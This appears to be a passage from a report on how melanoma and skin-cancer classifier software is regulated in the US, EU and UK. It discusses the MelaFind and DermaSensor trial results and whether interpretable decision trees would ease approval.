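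The FDA's rule for software that helps radiologists characterise suspected cancers, the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, requires the manufacturer's design file to contain a detailed description of the algorithm. But even a detailed description of a CNN's inputs, layers and outputs may not let anyone follow how it classified a particular lesion.

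In its 2026 order, the FDA lists overreliance on a device's output as a risk. It relies on labelling and user testing to limit this risk, and does not require the device to explain its output. The 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that explanations could even increase overreliance.

The two categories cover only devices for physicians. The March 2026 Federal Register order states that the FDA had by then authorised no phone or web app that gives the public diagnostic information about skin lesions.

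### MelaFind

MelaFind is closer to the measured-feature classifiers described earlier than to a CNN. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011) describes how it works. A handheld camera takes ten images of a lesion in different bands of light, from blue to near infrared. The software checks the images' quality, finds the lesion's outline, and calculates a set of features, which it uses to estimate how disorganised the lesion's structure is. The dermatologist sees the images and a positive or negative result. The device does not show which features led to the result, so it is not transparent even though it uses features instead of raw pixels.

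The main trial ran at seven US sites in 2007 and 2008. Dermatologists enrolled 1,831 pigmented lesions, had them all biopsied, and recorded beforehand whether they thought melanoma was possible. The analysis covered 1,632 lesions, of which 127 were melanomas and 48 were other high-grade lesions, such as severely abnormal naevi:

| | MelaFind | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas and other high-grade lesions flagged, out of 175 | 172 | 173 |
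| Other lesions not flagged, out of 1,457 | 157 | 82 |

The dermatologists "flagged" a lesion if they diagnosed melanoma or could not rule it out. The main analysis excluded the 20 lesions they were sure were melanomas. Among the rest, MelaFind flagged 112 of 114 melanomas (98.3%) and had a specificity of 10.6%, compared with 5.5% for the dermatologists. The 98% and 10% that Gareau and colleagues list come from these MelaFind results.

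MelaFind's high sensitivity is less impressive given that it flagged 90% of all the lesions. Flagging 90% at random would have caught about 158 of the 175 dangerous ones. If the dermatologists had skipped the biopsy whenever MelaFind gave a negative result, they would have avoided 157 biopsies of harmless lesions and missed two melanomas and one other high-grade lesion.

A second study compared MelaFind with 110 dermatologists who judged 65 melanomas and 65 other lesions from photographs and case histories. The dermatologists would have biopsied 72% of the melanomas and spared 51% of the other lesions, while MelaFind flagged 97% of the melanomas and spared 9% of the others. Four of the dermatologists caught at least 95% of the melanomas, and on average they spared 10% of the other lesions. This suggests that much of MelaFind's advantage in sensitivity came from a more cautious threshold,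 which a doctor could adopt without a device.

MelaFind could not read about 9% of the lesions, for reasons such as hair, air bubbles or failed images. Among the unreadable lesions with a pathology result, 18.7% were melanomas or other high-grade lesions, compared with 11.7% of those it flagged and 1.9% of those it called negative. The FDA used the device's label to tell dermatologists to re-evaluate unreadable lesions carefully for biopsy. A decision tree for melanoma that depends on measured features would need a similar instruction for lesions whose features cannot be measured.

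The advisory panel voted 10 to 6 that the device was safe, 8 to 6 that it was effective, and 8 to 7 that its benefits outweighed its risks. According to the FDA, members worried about use by doctors who were not dermatologists, poor training, negative results that might discourage a necessary biopsy, and lesions the device could not read. The FDA's account includes no concern about the device's lack of explanations. The agency approved MelaFind in November 2011 for trained dermatologists only, and only for lesions that they had not already diagnosed as likely melanoma.

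The FDA also required a study of MelaFind in ordinary use. Syfrah's *NCT01700114*, a copy of the trial registry entry, lists it as terminated. MelaFind is no longer on sale. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* attributes this to its low specificity, which led to unnecessary biopsies and limited its usefulness. The same article reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34% for melanoma for Nevisense, which is still available.

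### DermaSensor

DermaSensor uses scattered light instead of a photograph. A doctor touches the lesion with a handheld probe, which shines white light into the skin and records what scatters back. An algorithm, which the manufacturer keeps secret, analyses the intensity at 47 wavelengths. The device then displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". Lesions in the second group also get a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score means the lesion is more similar to cancers. A decision tree could use the same 47 inputs, and a doctor could trace its path, but the doctor would find questions about scattered light at a given wavelength no more meaningful than the texture features discussed earlier.

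The FDA authorised the device in January 2024. The agency's review summary, which Innolitics' *DEN230008* reproduces, describes a trial in which 30 primary care physicians at 22 sites in the United States and Australia scanned and biopsied 1,579 suspicious lesions from 1,005 patients. Of the lesions, 224 were high-risk, meaning basal cell carcinomas, squamous cell carcinomas, melanomas or highly atypical naevi.

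| | DermaSensor | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for high-risk lesions | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Specificity | 20.7% | 54.2% |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The device and the physicians used very different thresholds. The FDA estimated that the physicians' specificity would have been 9.0% at a threshold that matched the device's sensitivity. It accepted the device's low specificity because a missed cancer is more harmful than an unnecessary referral, and because the device only assists the doctor's decision.

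Specificity also depends on who chooses the lesions. DermaSensor (2026), the manufacturer, reports a specificity of 61% in an early study in which patients chose the lesions themselves. Those lesions were probably easier to recognise as harmless than ones a physician had already found suspicious.

The overall sensitivity is a poor measure of how well the device detects melanoma, because 176 of the 224 high-risk lesions were basal or squamous cell carcinomas. The device flagged 24 of the 29 melanomas (83%), but it also flagged 79% of the low-risk lesions, so in this trial it barely distinguished the two. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for melanoma could be anywhere from 64% to 94%.

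DermaSensor's special controls also set a 90% target for lesions with a high potential to spread. The device flagged 42 of 48 melanomas and highly atypical naevi (87.5%). Among patients aged 40 and over, for whom the FDA authorised it, the device flagged 37 of 41 (90.2%). One more miss would have lowered this to 87.8%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 77% to 97%, so meeting the target on 41 lesions is weak evidence that the device would meet it on new patients.

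The manufacturer also had to show that the device helps doctors. In three studies, primary care physicians decided from photographs whether to refer patients, with and without the device's result:

| Lesions in the study | Physicians | Sensitivity without and with the result | Specificity without and with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of suspected skin cancer | 108 | 82.0%, 91.4% | 44.2%, 32.4% |
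| Mostly pigmented | 77 | 80.5%, 86.3% | 45.7%, 35.1% |
| Suspected melanoma | 118 | 73.7%, 81.8% | 44.2%, 38.6% |

Physicians who saw the device's result referred more cancers but also more harmless lesions. Their AUC rose by between 0.015 and 0.054, so part of the gain came from better judgement and part from greater caution. In the study of pigmented lesions, physicians changed 248 decisions from a wrong "do not refer" to a correct "refer", and 49 in the opposite direction. The FDA accepted these studies as evidence that the device helps, although physicians saw no reasons for its results.

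What users get instead of reasons is a guide to the score. A sheet from DermaSensor gives the share of lesions that were malignant in each band of scores. The FDA's figures for the trial show the same pattern and allow a comparison with the lesions that the device marked "Monitor":

| Result | Lesions | High-risk lesions | Share that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
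| Investigate Further, score 1–3 | 592 | 35 | 5.9% |
| Investigate Further, score 4–7 | 456 | 84 | 18.4% |
| Investigate Further, score 8–10 | 240 | 95 | 39.6% |

This information helps a doctor judge how worried to be and whether to refer the patient, but not whether the device is wrong about a particular lesion. The lowest scores also add little, since only 3.3% of the 213 lesions with a score of 2 were high-risk, about the same as for "Monitor".

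A single scan is not very reliable either. In a separate test, physicians scanned each of 64 lesions several times. A repeat scan agreed with a positive result 95% of the time, but with a negative result only 46% of the time. When a lesion scored 8 or less, a second scan gave the same score less than 37.5% of the time. The FDA called the repeatability of negative results and scores low, but accepted it given the clinical results and had the figures included in the labelling.

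The FDA also used the label to address the device's limits on darker skin. The trial included only 12 melanomas or highly atypical naevi in patients with the three darkest of the six standard skin types. The device flagged 10 of them and the physicians flagged 8. According to the label, doctors should base referrals for suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern.

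### Where US law does reward readability

US law exempts some software from device regulation altogether, and here it does matter whether a clinician can see the reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
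2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Unlike a CNN, a readable tree is well suited to the fourth condition. But software that classifies a dermoscopic photograph fails the first condition even if its rules are readable, and so does DermaSensor, which analyses scattered light.

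A tree could meet all four conditions if a dermatologist examined the lesion and typed in its asymmetry, colours and diameter, as with the ABCD score. The exemption therefore favours readable rules only when a person does the measuring. Such rules have worked best in that setting, but automated classifiers are meant to save people that work. According to the FDA's *CDRH New*, the agency held a town hall on 11 March 2026 on its final guidance about decision-support software, so manufacturers have recent advice on which software is exempt.

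### The European Union

In the European Union, a melanoma classifier must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death. There is therefore a strong case for putting software in class III if it could lead a doctor to leave a melanoma in place. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before it goes on sale.

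The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence, show that the software performs reliably and repeatably, and explain its purpose and limits in the instructions. The regulation does not require the model to be interpretable or to explain individual results.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that a notified body has to assess. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

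- **Article 13** requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and overrule it.
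- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It covers a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A melanoma classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device, so this right would not normally cover it.

Article 13 goes further than the FDA's controls because it requires systems to be designed so that users can interpret their output. A black box with a well-explained score could probably still comply, since the article does not require users to be able to follow the calculation.

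These duties do not yet apply to melanoma classifiers. The AI Act as adopted set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. As of December 2026, the Medical Device Regulation is still the main hurdle.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. This right could matter if a program discharged patients on its own, but much less if a dermatologist made the decision after seeing the program's output.

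### The United Kingdom

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is the best-known test case for such software in the UK. It analyses dermoscopic images of lesions from patients referred by family doctors for suspected skin cancer, and sorts the lesions by how urgently a specialist should see them. DERM is a neural network whose calculation a doctor cannot follow, and it received a class III certificate under the EU's medical device rules in 2025.

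The UK's device regulations, like the EU's, cover safety, performance and instructions for use, and do not require an interpretable model. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use, assessed DERM separately. In 2025 it said hospitals could use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence on its results, including how well it works for people with black or brown skin. NICE's conditions do not cover the reasons behind DERM's verdicts.

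### What a readable tree would make easier

A manufacturer with a readable tree would still have to meet the FDA's special controls, but some of the paperwork, such as the required analysis of software hazards, would be simpler. The manufacturer could check how each path through the tree could harm a patient. With a CNN, the manufacturer has to look for hazards by testing, and may miss the ones that nobody thought to test for.

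A decision tree would also make the device's label easier to write. If only five training lesions reached a leaf, the manufacturer would know that the tree had few training examples of that kind of lesion and could warn doctors. After the device is on sale, investigators could trace a missed melanoma to a wrong measurement or a bad rule.

In its Federal Register order, the FDA says that updating a classifier by changing its training data or the cut-offs that determine its output would probably require a new 510(k), unless the agency had approved a plan for the changes in advance. If a manufacturer moved one cut-off in a decision tree from 6 mm to 5 mm, it could list exactly which test lesions were classified differently and why. But if it regrew the tree from more data, most of the tree's questions might change, and the FDA's reviewers would have to assess a new set of rules.

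### What a readable tree would not excuse

Readable rules would not make up for low sensitivity. The boosted trees of Brutti and colleagues flagged only half the share of melanomas that the FDA asks for. A manufacturer could lower the threshold until the trees flagged 90% of melanomas, but it would then have to justify the extra false alarms. The FDA approved MelaFind with a specificity of about 10%, but the device did not last on the market.

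Good results on archived images would not be enough for the FDA either. The C5.0 method of Gareau and colleagues had better reported results than MelaFind or DermaSensor, but only on a small set of images that the software could measure. The manufacturer would have to test the tree on lesions that dermatologists had chosen, in the patients for whom it is intended, and give results for different ages and skin types.

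A decision tree could have difficulty meeting the requirement for consistent results. It always gives the same answer for the same measurements, but two photographs of the same lesion rarely produce exactly the same measurements. Because the tree uses sharp cut-offs, a slightly different outline can change the classification, as it did for the invented lesion. The manufacturer would therefore have to test the camera, the outlining program and the rules together.

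Finally, the manufacturer would have to show in a study that doctors diagnose more accurately with the tree than without it. If the device displayed its path through the tree, the doctors in the study would use that display too.
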